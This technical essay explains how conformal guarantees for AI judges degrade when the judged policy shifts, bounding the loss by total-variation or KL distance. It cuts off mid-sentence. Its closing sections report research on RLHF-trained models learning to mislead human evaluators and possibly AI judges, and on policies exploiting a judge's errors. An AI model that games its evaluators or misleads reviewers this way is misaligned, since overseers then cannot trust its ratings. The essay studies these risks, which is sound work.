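# Bounding the coverage loss of AI judges by the KL or total-variation distance between policies

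## Calibrated AI judges and what their guarantee promises

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models in place of a human. Developers use judges because human labels are slow and expensive, and they use the verdicts in leaderboards, training data and reward signals for later models. But some judges favour whichever answer comes first, and many attach high confidence to verdicts that most people would reject. Anyone who relies on a judge will want to know how often it agrees with people, preferably with a proof that the figure is correct.

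To get such a number, a developer usually draws a sample of outputs from the model under evaluation, asks people to grade them, and runs the judge on the same outputs. The developer then uses the comparison to decide when to trust the judge. The human-graded sample is called the calibration set. The model that wrote the outputs is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the policy that produced the calibration set's outputs is the reference policy. If the developer then trains the model further, the policy changes, and the judge's agreement with people may fall. How far it can fall depends on how much the policy has changed and on the exact terms of the original guarantee.

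### Split conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error bound to any predictor, regardless of how it works. The simplest, split conformal prediction, uses one part of the data to build the predictor and a separate part to calibrate it (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). An AI judge is already built, so all the labelled data can be used for calibration.

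Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5, and humans have also rated n calibration answers. Each calibration answer gets a score that measures the judge's error, such as the absolute difference between its rating and the human rating. The scores are sorted from small to large, and the threshold q is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated miss rate. For a new answer, the procedure reports every rating within q of the judge's own.

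Suppose nine calibration answers have scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.1, and α is 0.2. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 1.2. If the judge rates a new answer 3.6, the interval runs from 2.4 to 4.8, and the human rating should be a 3 or a 4.

The new answer also has a score, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer. If the ten answers are interchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks (ignoring ties), so it is among the lowest eight with probability 8/10. Coverage, the probability that the guarantee holds on a new example, is therefore 80%. A bad judge produces large scores and wide intervals, but coverage is still 80% because the argument doesn't depend on the judge's quality.

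The guarantee does require the examples to be interchangeable. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution of all n + 1 examples stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but nine answers from one policy and a tenth from another generally are not, because the tenth may be more likely than the others to have a high score.

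Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied nine conformal methods to judge ratings with a coverage target of 90%. With GPT-4o mini judging 1,600 machine-written summaries, one method produced intervals for factual consistency that averaged 0.69 points wide and contained the human rating 90.9% of the time. For coherence, the narrowest intervals that reached the target were 2.87 points wide, on a scale that spans four points. On reasoning datasets of about 200 examples, several methods fell well short of the target, and one reached only 69% coverage. Small samples alone should not cause this, because the conformal guarantee holds on average at any sample size. The shortfall more likely comes from how those methods fit and calibrate on so little data.

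Valid intervals can also be too wide to be useful. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports that, for judges of images and text, some methods produced intervals that covered nearly 100% of human ratings but, after rounding to whole ratings, ran from 1 to 5 for every example. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the interval approach to several judges at once.

### A guarantee for the verdicts a judge accepts

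Intervals suit judges that give ratings, but many judges pick the better of two answers. For these judges, a conformal set that contains both answers is uninformative. The alternative is to let the judge abstain and to bound its error on the cases it decides.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out a guarantee of this kind. The judge gives each comparison a confidence between 0 and 1 and returns a verdict only if the confidence reaches a threshold λ. The aim is a λ for which

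P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

and the procedure finds one with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Judge error is the probability that the verdict differs from the human one; the quantity under control here is selective error, which is judge error among accepted cases.

For a candidate threshold λ, we count the calibration cases the judge accepts and the disagreements among them. The number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution, so we can compute an exact upper confidence bound on the true error rate. This bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of seeing so few disagreements is still at least δ. For example, if the judge accepts 100 cases and gets 8 wrong, the bound at δ = 0.1 is about 12.7%, which passes a limit of 15%. If a looser threshold accepts 200 cases with 24 wrong, it fails because the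 bound is about 15.5%, even though the observed error rate is 12%.

If many thresholds are tested on the same data, a bad one may pass by chance. Jung and colleagues address this with fixed-sequence testing. They start from the strictest threshold, such as 0.999, work downwards in a preset order, stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has probability at most δ, so the whole search has the same error bound as a single test. The common alternative, a Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds and would make the judge abstain more.

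They also chain judges together. A cheap model judges first, and the cases on which it abstains go to a stronger one. Each of the m models gets its own threshold at level δ/m, so the total chance of failure stays below δ. To measure confidence, they use a method they call simulated annotators. The judge is given several sets of example human preferences and predicts a verdict under each, and its confidence is the average probability of the winning answer.

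Their main test on chatbot conversations used ChatArena, a set of 5,200 human-labelled comparisons, with a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They calibrated on 500 examples, aimed for 85% agreement with δ = 0.1, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits. The chain gave verdicts on 63.2% of comparisons, and agreement reached the target in 91.0% of splits, just above the promised 90%. When GPT-4-turbo judged every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. When Jung and colleagues chose the loosest threshold whose observed error was below 15%, with no confidence bound, GPT-4-turbo met the target in only 54.4% of splits, close to the half one would expect from a threshold set right at the limit. People also agreed with one another less on the cases where the chain abstained (0.815) than on those it judged (0.902).

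Papers on selective judging usually call that 63.2% "coverage", but "acceptance rate" is a safer name because conformal coverage is a different quantity. The acceptance rate doesn't determine whether a judge has a sound guarantee, since a judge with a low rate can have one and a judge that accepts everything can lack one.

These results date from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the judges used. The proof does not depend on the judge's strength, but some of the later evidence is more mixed. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of threshold with newer judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, on choices among ten answers instead of two. The target was 81% agreement in at least 90% of splits. Single-threshold methods reached 81% agreement in roughly 48–79% of splits, while a two-stage method, which first builds a conformal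 shortlist and then picks from it, did so in more than 90%.

Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a failure of monotonicity, meaning that with many candidates, higher confidence no longer reliably means lower error. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* raises the same concern about pairs. This explanation seems incomplete, because the fixed-sequence argument needs a preset order and a valid test at each step, and it holds even if error rises and falls irregularly along the sequence. Irregularity leads instead to an early stop and more abstention. Part of the shortfall may be sampling error. Each split left about 1,500 examples for testing, and fewer after abstentions, so measured agreement can miss the target even when the true rate meets it.

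### Average guarantees and guarantees for most calibration sets

Split conformal prediction and the method of Jung and colleagues give different kinds of guarantee. The 80% in the nine-answer example is an average over calibration sets as well as over new answers. A developer has only one calibration set, and its coverage may be above or below 80%. Coverage is below 80% whenever at least eight of the nine calibration scores fall in the lowest 80% of the score distribution, which happens for 44% of calibration sets. For 7% of them, coverage is below 60%. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation, but a guarantee on the average does not limit it. The 1 − δ guarantee in Jung and colleagues' method does, because it requires all but a fraction δ of calibration sets to yield a threshold that meets the target.

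*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) aims at the average form of the guarantee for pairwise judges. It queries the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and averages the two preference probabilities so that any bias towards the first answer cancels out. The entropy of the average is the uncertainty score. It is 0.20 when the average probability for one answer is 0.95, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at an even split.

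To calibrate the judge, SCOPE keeps a running total, adding −α for each accepted verdict that is correct and 1 − α for each one that is wrong. It then uses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With 100 accepted cases and 8 errors again, but a target of α = 0.10, the total is 92 × (−0.1) + 8 × 0.9 = −2, so the threshold passes. It would fail the binomial test, because the upper bound on the error rate, 12.7%, is above 10%. This difference accounts for much of why an average guarantee lets the judge accept more cases.

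SCOPE's selective error at α = 0.10, averaged over 1,000 splits, was between 0.097 and 0.099 for four open-weight judges on three benchmarks. Acceptance rates varied far more, from 25% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, to 98% for the 32-billion-parameter version on RewardBench.

The theorem behind SCOPE is weaker than these figures suggest. Badshah and colleagues state that exchangeability alone keeps selective error at or below α for any sample size, but this fails in a simple case. If a judge errs 20% of the time whatever its uncertainty score, no threshold can bring its error down to an α of 10%. Yet in about 11% of calibration sets (0.8 to the tenth power), the ten verdicts with the lowest uncertainty will all be correct, the total will reach −1, and the rule will accept some cases, each with a 20% chance of error. The mistake in the proof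 is to treat the new example as exchangeable with the calibration examples after the threshold has been fitted to the calibration examples alone.

The underlying problem is that loosening the threshold can raise or lower the total loss, depending on whether the next verdict is right, so the loss is not monotone. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from coverage to other losses, but Lin and Dong (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that its standard finite-sample theorem does not apply to a loss of this form. They claim control only in the limit of large samples.

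Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a correction for a closely related rule. Let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed. For α below one half, the expected loss exceeds its target by at most 2(1 − α)E[K]/(n + 1), where E[K] is the average of K. With α = 0.10, n = 1,000 and an average K of 5, that is 0.9 percentage points. Dividing by an acceptance rate of one half gives 1.8 points of selective error. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) confirms that some excess is unavoidable in general, though it shrinks as the calibration set grows. SCOPE's measured error is therefore good evidence about its three benchmarks, but a user who wants a proof needs either the correction or the binomial bound.

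The same team used the binomial bound again for factual questions in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). They let an unsure judge search the web and try again before it abstains, with one threshold for each attempt. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Because they search over many pairs in practice, they also report a stricter variant that divides δ among the pairs.

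### Measuring how far a policy has moved

All of these methods assume that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration set. To measure how badly a new policy breaks this assumption, we need a measure of the distance between policies. Three are in common use, and a toy example is enough to define them. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and further training changes their probabilities as follows.

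| Response | Reference policy | New policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.00 |

The likelihood ratio of a response is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Response C is three times as likely under the new policy, while A and B are each somewhat less likely.

Total-variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event, where an event is any set of responses. Here the event "the response is C" gives the largest difference, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Adding the absolute differences in all the rows and halving the sum gives the same result, (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no response in common.

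KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with the average taken over responses from the new policy:

KL = 0.4 ln 0.80 + 0.3 ln 0.75 + 0.3 ln 3 ≈ 0.154.

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. KL depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them gives about 0.117. From here on, KL means the divergence of the new policy from the reference. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the new policy can produce a response that the reference policy never would.

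A real language model has far too many possible responses to list in such a table. But it writes a response one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens. Anyone with access to both models can compute this sum for any response. Averaging it over many responses from the new policy estimates the KL divergence per whole response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models on human preferences, often penalizes this same divergence.

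If a judge for the toy policy agrees with people on A and B but disagrees with them on C, its error on outputs from the reference policy is 10%. A developer who labels a large sample of those outputs will measure 10%, and every calibration method above will correctly use that rate. Under the new policy the judge's error is 30%, although neither the judge nor the human standard has changed. Jung and colleagues tested their thresholds on outputs from models absent from the calibration set, and agreement held up, but their theorem does not cover that case.

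## How total-variation distance bounds the loss of coverage

In the toy example, the judge's error rose by 20 percentage points, exactly the total-variation (TV) distance between the two policies. This is the largest possible increase, because "the judge is wrong" is an event, and TV limits the change in any event's probability. The same reasoning applies to a judge whose threshold comes from a random calibration set.

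### The basic bound

Suppose a developer has labelled n outputs of the reference policy and computed the threshold q. From then on q is a fixed number. A new example consists of a prompt, a response and a human label, and it is covered if its score is at most q. Write P for the distribution of examples under the reference policy and Q for their distribution under the new one. "The score is at most q" is a single event, so by the definition of TV

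Q(score ≤ q) ≥ P(score ≤ q) − TV(P, Q).

This holds for every calibration set the developer might have drawn. Averaging over calibration sets turns the first term on the right into the coverage of split conformal prediction, which is at least 1 − α, and so

coverage under the new policy ≥ 1 − α − TV.

With a 90% target and a total-variation distance of 0.05 between the policies, coverage is at least 85%. The proof requires the calibration set to come from the reference policy and the new example to be independent of the calibration set. It makes no assumption about the judge or how the policy changed.

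The TV distance here is between distributions of whole examples. If prompts and human standards stay the same, it equals the TV distance between the two policies' response distributions for a prompt, averaged over prompts. For a judge that compares two answers written independently by the new policy, it can be as large as 2t − t², where t is the TV distance for a single answer.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives essentially this argument. It misstates the underlying bound for functions between −1 and 1, which should be twice TV, but its conclusion holds because it applies the bound to a function between 0 and 1. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) gives the general bound, which is that the average of any quantity between A and B changes by at most (B − A) × TV. For an event, the range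 is 1, so the bound is TV. The gap between a judge's rating and a human's on a scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4, so a TV of 0.05 can raise the average gap by up to 0.2 points.

*C-GRPO* (2026) reaches the same bound by a different route, in work on training language models. One can draw an example from each distribution so that the two are identical with probability 1 − TV. Identical examples are either both covered or both missed, so coverage can differ only in the remaining cases. The paper also reports a test with Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated for 88% coverage on grade-school mathematics problems. Coverage stayed above the bound on the shifted test sets, and well above it on GPQA-Diamond, which contains very hard science questions. Coverage should stay above any correct worst-case bound, so the result is weak evidence about how tight this one is.

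A developer with only one calibration set needs a guarantee for that set, not for the average. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) supplies one: with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, coverage is at least

1 − α − TV − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Adding labelled examples shrinks the last term but not the TV term. With δ = 0.1, the last term is 5.5 percentage points for 500 examples and 1.7 for 5,000.

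To use any of these bounds, the developer needs a value for TV. Correia and Louizos say it is impractical to estimate without access to the probability densities, but language models provide their probabilities. TV equals the average, over responses from the reference policy, of 1 minus the likelihood ratio, with negative values counted as zero. In the toy example, A contributes 0.5 × 0.20, B contributes 0.4 × 0.25 and C contributes nothing, which again gives 0.2. Each averaged value lies between 0 and 1, so one response to each of 2,000 sampled prompts is enough to estimate TV within about three percentage points with 95% confidence.

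### The general theorem and its factor of two

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general result, which doesn't require the examples to be independent or the calibration examples to share a distribution. It would apply, for instance, to a developer who labels outputs from many successive checkpoints of a training run. Each calibration example i gets a weight between 0 and 1, fixed before anyone sees the data, and the threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new one, let Zⁱ be the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped, and let R(Z) be the list of scores. Then

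coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)),

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of example i divided by one plus the sum of all n weights.

The proof is easiest to follow with equal weights. A score is strange if it exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 scores. In any sequence, at most a share α of the scores can be strange, and the procedure misses the new example exactly when the last score is strange. Swapping moves the new example to position i, so the probability of a miss equals the probability that the score at position i is strange in Zⁱ. That probability differs from the corresponding one in Z by at most the TV distance between the two lists of scores. Averaging over all n + 1 positions bounds the probability of a miss by α plus the average TV distance, because the probability of a strange score in Z averages at most α.

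For independent examples, a lemma in the same paper bounds the TV between Z and Zⁱ by 2t − t², where t is the TV between a calibration example and the new one. When t is 0.05, this bound is 0.0975, almost twice the loss that the direct argument allows. The bound is larger because the swap puts an output of the new policy among the calibration examples and an output of the reference policy at the end, so the two sequences differ in two places. The direct argument changes only the new example.

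The direct bound's advantage is close to a factor of two for small t and disappears as t approaches 1. Apart from a factor of n/(n + 1), the direct bound is never worse, because the last position alone puts Z and Zⁱ at least t apart in TV distance. (For the score version, t is the TV distance between single scores.) The direct bound is therefore the better choice for a developer who has calibrated on one reference policy. When the calibration scores are independent of the new one, *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), a paper on robot control, also omits the factor of two from its bound, which is a weighted sum of TV distances between single scores.

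The general theorem is more useful when the policy drifts. Suppose the policy moves by at most ε in TV between one labelled example and the next, and each example gets ρ times the weight of the one after it. The coverage loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 4 percentage points for ε = 0.0002 and ρ = 0.99. The weighting also shrinks the effective sample, because these weights add up to only about 100 examples however many the developer has labelled. On Australian electricity data with a 90% target, Barber and colleagues found that the same weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. Weights that depend on the data, such as likelihood ratios, require a different analysis.

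### When the bound is exact

TV alone cannot give a tighter bound than the basic one. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) showed that, at a fixed threshold, the lowest coverage for any distribution within a given TV of the original is the original coverage minus that TV. (Their result also covers shifts in which every score moves a little.) In the worst case, the shift moves probability from scores below the threshold to scores above it. For a policy, this means replacing a share of its good responses with ones on which the judge fails, possibly including responses that the reference policy would never write.

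The developer can make up for the lost coverage by calibrating for a miss rate of α − TV instead of α. In the earlier example with nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, allowing for a TV of 0.1 raises the threshold from the eighth score, 1.2, to the ninth, 2.1. The interval around the judge's rating of 3.6 then runs from 1.5 to 5.7, so it includes human ratings from 2 to 5 instead of only 3 and 4. If TV is α or more, no finite threshold guarantees the target coverage.

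An additive loss matters most when the target error is small. If a judge is allowed to miss 1% of examples, a TV distance of 0.05 raises that limit to 6%. Barber and colleagues point this out and derive a multiplicative alternative, which requires stronger assumptions about the shift. They also note that coverage may rise or fall, and that predicting which requires knowing more about the data.

### When the bound is empty

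Suppose further training teaches a policy to open every answer with "Great question!", which the reference policy never did, and changes nothing else. The probability that an answer starts with those words rises from 0 to 1, so TV is 1 and the lower bound on coverage is below zero. But if the phrase doesn't affect how the judge or the human raters score answers, the judge's error does not change.

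Much smaller changes of style can have nearly the same effect. Suppose an answer has 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit. At each place, independently, the reference policy picks either synonym with equal probability, while the new policy picks the first 70% of the time. The TV is then about 0.64, because you can usually tell which policy wrote the answer by counting the first synonyms. Long answers contain many such choices, so TV between whole responses can be close to 1 even if a reader would hardly notice the effect of training.

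In Jung and colleagues' test on chatbots absent from the calibration set, agreement reached the target in more than 90% of splits at every level they tried, although the judges abstained slightly more often. The TV between the long answers of different chatbots is probably close to 1, so the bound would have given no useful guarantee. But nobody had trained those chatbots to score well with the judges, and a policy trained on a judge's verdicts may well learn to produce more of the answers that the judge gets wrong.

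### Comparing scores instead of responses

Whether an example is covered depends only on its score, so the bound needs only the TV between the two score distributions. This is never larger than the TV between the responses, since any event about scores is also an event about examples. The theorem of Barber and colleagues therefore compares lists of scores. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same principle for KL and similar divergences, though a technical condition excludes TV itself. In the greeting example, the scores have the same distribution under both policies, so the bound correctly gives a loss of zero. Barber and colleagues construct a regression example in which the TV between score lists tends to zero as the sample grows, while the TV between the data sequences does not.

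A score measures the disagreement between judge and human, so its distribution under the new policy is unknown until people have labelled some of the new outputs. A developer who has those labels could measure coverage directly. Score-level bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why the actual loss is often small than for certifying in advance that it will be small.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, also criticize TV for not reflecting where two score distributions differ. If training rearranges only scores far below the threshold, TV may be large while coverage stays the same. Their first alternative is the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the two distributions' shares of scores below the threshold. It bounds the coverage loss and never exceeds the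 TV between the score distributions. Estimating it requires labelled examples from both policies but no densities.

The second alternative is the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The coverage loss is at most √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the calibration scores. The square root appears because the worst shift moves only the scores just below the threshold. If the density there is L, a share m of the scores occupies a strip of width m/L. Those scores must move m/(2L) on average to cross the threshold, which is m²/(2L) when averaged over all scores. Setting this equal to W and solving for m gives the bound. With L = 1 and W = 0.01, coverage could fall by 14 percentage points. This version also needs labels from both policies, and the scores must have a bounded density. It does not apply to a score that only records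 whether the judge was right or wrong, because such a score has no density.

The bound becomes much smaller if no score can move far. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) shows that the loss is then at most L times the largest move. With L = 1, that is 1 percentage point if every score moves by at most 0.01. Correia and Louizos bound the average loss over all values of α by LW, without the square root. But a developer uses only one α, and the loss at that α can be large even when the average is small.

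Two of these papers try to avoid using labels from the new distribution. Correia and Louizos compute the score that each possible label would produce. The true score must lie between the lowest and highest of these, which bounds the unknown distribution. The method suits classifiers, but for a judge of pairs the bounds would be wide, ranging from people always siding with the judge to never doing so. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that such bounds can be loose, and use them mainly to choose weights for the calibration data.

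Siahkali and colleagues instead treat a classifier's own predictions on the new data as correct labels. They guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α minus two terms, one for the classifier's loss on the old data and one for the size of the shift. The guarantee assumes that each label stays as common as before and that the inputs for each label move only a limited distance. RLHF aims to make good answers more common, so the first assumption would probably fail for quality ratings. The method can also do worse than ordinary calibration. On a mildly distorted version of CIFAR-100, an image dataset, its simplest form covered 42% of examples against a target of 80%, while ordinary calibration on the undistorted images covered 75%. A more careful form, which gives random labels to uncertain images, covered 93% but needed much larger prediction sets. The response-level TV bound is loose, but it requires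 only the two models' probabilities.

### The bound for a judge that abstains

A judge that abstains has a guarantee on its selective error, which is a ratio, and so the basic bound doesn't apply directly. Let a be the acceptance rate under the reference policy and suppose that selective error there is at most α. Then, under the new policy,

selective error ≤ α + TV/a.

This bound is a short derivation from the lemma of Farinhas and colleagues. Pick a number c between 0 and 1. Give each case the value 1 − c if the judge accepts it and is wrong, −c if the judge accepts it and is right, and 0 if the judge abstains. The average value is positive exactly when selective error exceeds c. All values lie between −c and 1 − c, a range of 1, so a change of policy can raise the average by at most TV. Under the reference policy the average is at most αa − ca. For c = α + TV/a this equals −TV, so under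 the new policy the average is at most zero, and selective error is at most c. (If c is above 1, the bound is true but empty.)

In the ChatArena result of Jung and colleagues, for example, α = 0.15 and the acceptance rate is 63.2%. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the judges accept 632, and up to 95 of those verdicts may be wrong. A TV of 0.05, measured on whole comparisons with both answers included, lets the new policy replace 50 cases with others. The error rate rises most when accepted cases that the judges get right are replaced with accepted cases that they get wrong. That makes 145 errors out of 632, or about 23%, which matches the formula: 0.15 + 0.05/0.632 ≈ 0.23. Replacing 50 abstentions with errors would give 145 out of 682, or 21%, and replacing 50 correct verdicts with abstentions would give 95 out of 582, or 16%.

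So the guaranteed agreement falls from 85% to 77%. For GPT-4-turbo without abstention, the same total-variation distance could lower agreement from about 78% to 73%. The 1 − δ confidence level is unchanged, because the bound applies to every threshold whose selective error was originally at most α.

A judge that abstains often is more fragile under this bound, because a policy change that affects a small share of all responses can cause errors in a large share of the accepted ones. One judge calibrated with SCOPE accepted only 25% of cases on MT-Bench at a target error rate of 10%. With a TV of 0.05, the bound on its selective error rises to 30%.

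Measuring the acceptance rate under the new policy can tighten the bound, and it requires only running the judge on new outputs, without labels. Suppose the rate in the ChatArena example has dropped from 63.2% to 60%. Then at least 3.2 points of the 5-point shift went to abstentions, which leaves at most 1.8 points for new errors. Selective error is therefore at most (9.5 + 1.8)/60, or about 19%. If acceptance instead rises to 65%, the bound tightens less, to 14.5/65, or about 22%.

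A developer who expects a shift can also allow for it in the calibration by requiring that the upper confidence bound on the error, plus TV/a, stay below α at each threshold. With the numbers above, this lowers the permitted error from 15% to about 7%. The judge must be stricter to meet that limit, which reduces a and lowers the limit again, so there may be no threshold that passes. At the usual strict starting threshold, the judge accepts almost nothing, so TV/a is very large and fixed-sequence testing would stop at the first test. The developer therefore has to choose a looser starting threshold in advance, for example by running the judge on unlabelled outputs from the reference policy to see how many cases each threshold accepts.

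## What KL-regularized RLHF changes and what it holds fixed

Every bound above uses the distance between two distributions of whole examples, including human labels. A developer cannot compute that distance directly, because nobody knows the probability that a person will give a particular label. The developer can compute each model's probability for a response, and this is enough if further training changes only the policy.

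### Prompts, responses and labels

An example comes about in three steps: a user or a dataset supplies a prompt x, the policy writes a response y, and a person gives a label h. Under the reference policy, the probability of the example is

P(x, y, h) = ρ(x) × π_ref(y | x) × H(h | x, y).

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, and H gives the probability of each label for a given prompt and response. H is a distribution because two people may label the same response differently. The new distribution Q replaces π_ref with the new policy π. A judge that samples its verdicts adds a fourth factor, which is also the same in P and Q.

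Dividing Q by P cancels everything except π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the likelihood ratio of the response. TV and KL depend only on this ratio and its distribution, so the TV or KL between the distributions of whole examples equals the prompt-averaged TV or KL between the two policies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also sets up the training problem with one joint distribution of prompts and responses for each policy. Extending that setup to include human labels takes one line.

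A small average TV distance can hide a large change on some prompts. If training leaves the policy unchanged on nine tenths of prompts and moves it by a TV distance of 0.5 on the rest, the average is 0.05. Judge error can then rise by at most 5 percentage points over all prompts, but by as much as 50 points on the affected ones.

For a judge that compares two answers, the distance depends on which models write them. If the new policy writes both independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, the logarithms add, and the KL doubles. If the new policy writes one answer and a fixed baseline model writes the other, the baseline's factor cancels and the KL is the same as for a single answer. In the toy example, a second new answer raises the KL from 0.154 to 0.308. It raises the TV from 0.2 to 0.32, which is the increase in the probability that at least one of the two answers is C, from 19% to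 51%. Comparing against a fixed baseline therefore gives a stronger guarantee, provided the calibration comparisons used the same baseline.

### When the prompts, the judge or the labellers change too

If the prompts also change, the joint KL gains a second term, the KL of the new prompt distribution from the old one. The joint TV is at most the TV between the prompt distributions plus the average TV between the policies on the new prompts. A developer who calibrates on a training dataset and then deploys to customers cannot compute the prompt term, because nobody has a formula for the probability of a user's prompt. The simplest remedy is to draw the calibration prompts from deployment traffic.

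In a long conversation, a user's second message depends on the model's first answer, so the developer can treat the whole conversation as one example. The users' behaviour then cancels just as the labels do, as long as users would react to the same text in the same way, and the KL adds up over the model's turns.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" in *PromptOps* to mean a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human raters when the stream of cases changes. They gave judges 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. In one setting, GPT-5.4-nano judged with a rubric that an optimizer had rewritten to fit earlier feedback. Its average error rose from 0.37 points just before the change to 0.66 just after, which was 12% worse than with the original prompt. Further rewrites reduced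 the error to 0.52 by the end of the stream. A bound based on policy probabilities would not cover this case, because the experiment changed which conversations reached the judge.

Judge error can also change when a developer edits the judge's prompt or a provider updates the model behind it, even if the policy stays the same and TV is zero. The human labels don't depend on the judge, so the developer can run the new version on the old calibration set and compute a new threshold without collecting more labels. For a judge that never abstains, error rises by at most the share of cases on which the two versions give different verdicts. If they differ on 3% of the new policy's outputs, the update adds at most 3 percentage points to the error.

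The factorization still holds when labellers are inconsistent, because H already includes their inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. This inconsistency limits how well any judge can agree with people, but the bounds still hold if raters are just as inconsistent after training as before.

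A change in the labellers' standards does break it. The same paper warns of reference-point effects, which could make H depend on the policy. If raters compare each answer with others they saw recently, a better policy raises their expectations, and an answer that once earned a 4 may now earn a 3. No distance between policies accounts for this shift. A developer can test for it by mixing some of the old calibration answers into each new batch and checking whether their ratings have changed.

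### A policy that learns to persuade people

Even if human standards stay fixed, training may lead a policy towards wrong answers that people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both with known correct answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF and hired people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They ran the passage experiment twice, once with a reward model (a model that predicts human ratings) built for the task and once with one built from general chatbot preferences.

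| Setting | Rise in human approval (points) | Human error before RLHF | Human error after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Among programs that were wrong both before and after training, the share that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

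None of this requires H to change. The evaluators might have misjudged the same persuasive answers before training, but the initial policy wrote fewer of them. The bounds on agreement between judge and human therefore still hold, but agreement is weaker evidence of correctness. A judge that accepts exactly the answers people accept has 100% agreement before and after training, even if many more of those answers are wrong after training.

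The TV distance also limits the rise in human error. Ignoring sampling error, the increase of 15.6 percentage points in the first row means that the policies were at least 0.156 apart in TV. Developers can protect correctness by calibrating the judge against careful expert labels instead of quick ratings, because the bounds then limit the loss of agreement with the experts.

Researchers dispute how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of its findings. During training on the passage questions, the code cut the passages so short that the policy usually could not have identified the right answer. When the reviewers corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original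 claim, although they did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model can identify the right answer than of what RLHF does in general.

Later work gives the concern some independent support. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language studied became more frequent on the paper's Marketplace benchmark. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training models to change another language model's beliefs, mainly about historical criminal trials, greatly amplified several misaligned persuasion strategies. That experiment rewarded persuasion itself, so it does not show that ordinary RLHF teaches such strategies. But the reader was a language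 model, like an AI judge, so a policy might learn answers that mislead both the judge and people.

### The objective and its solution

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

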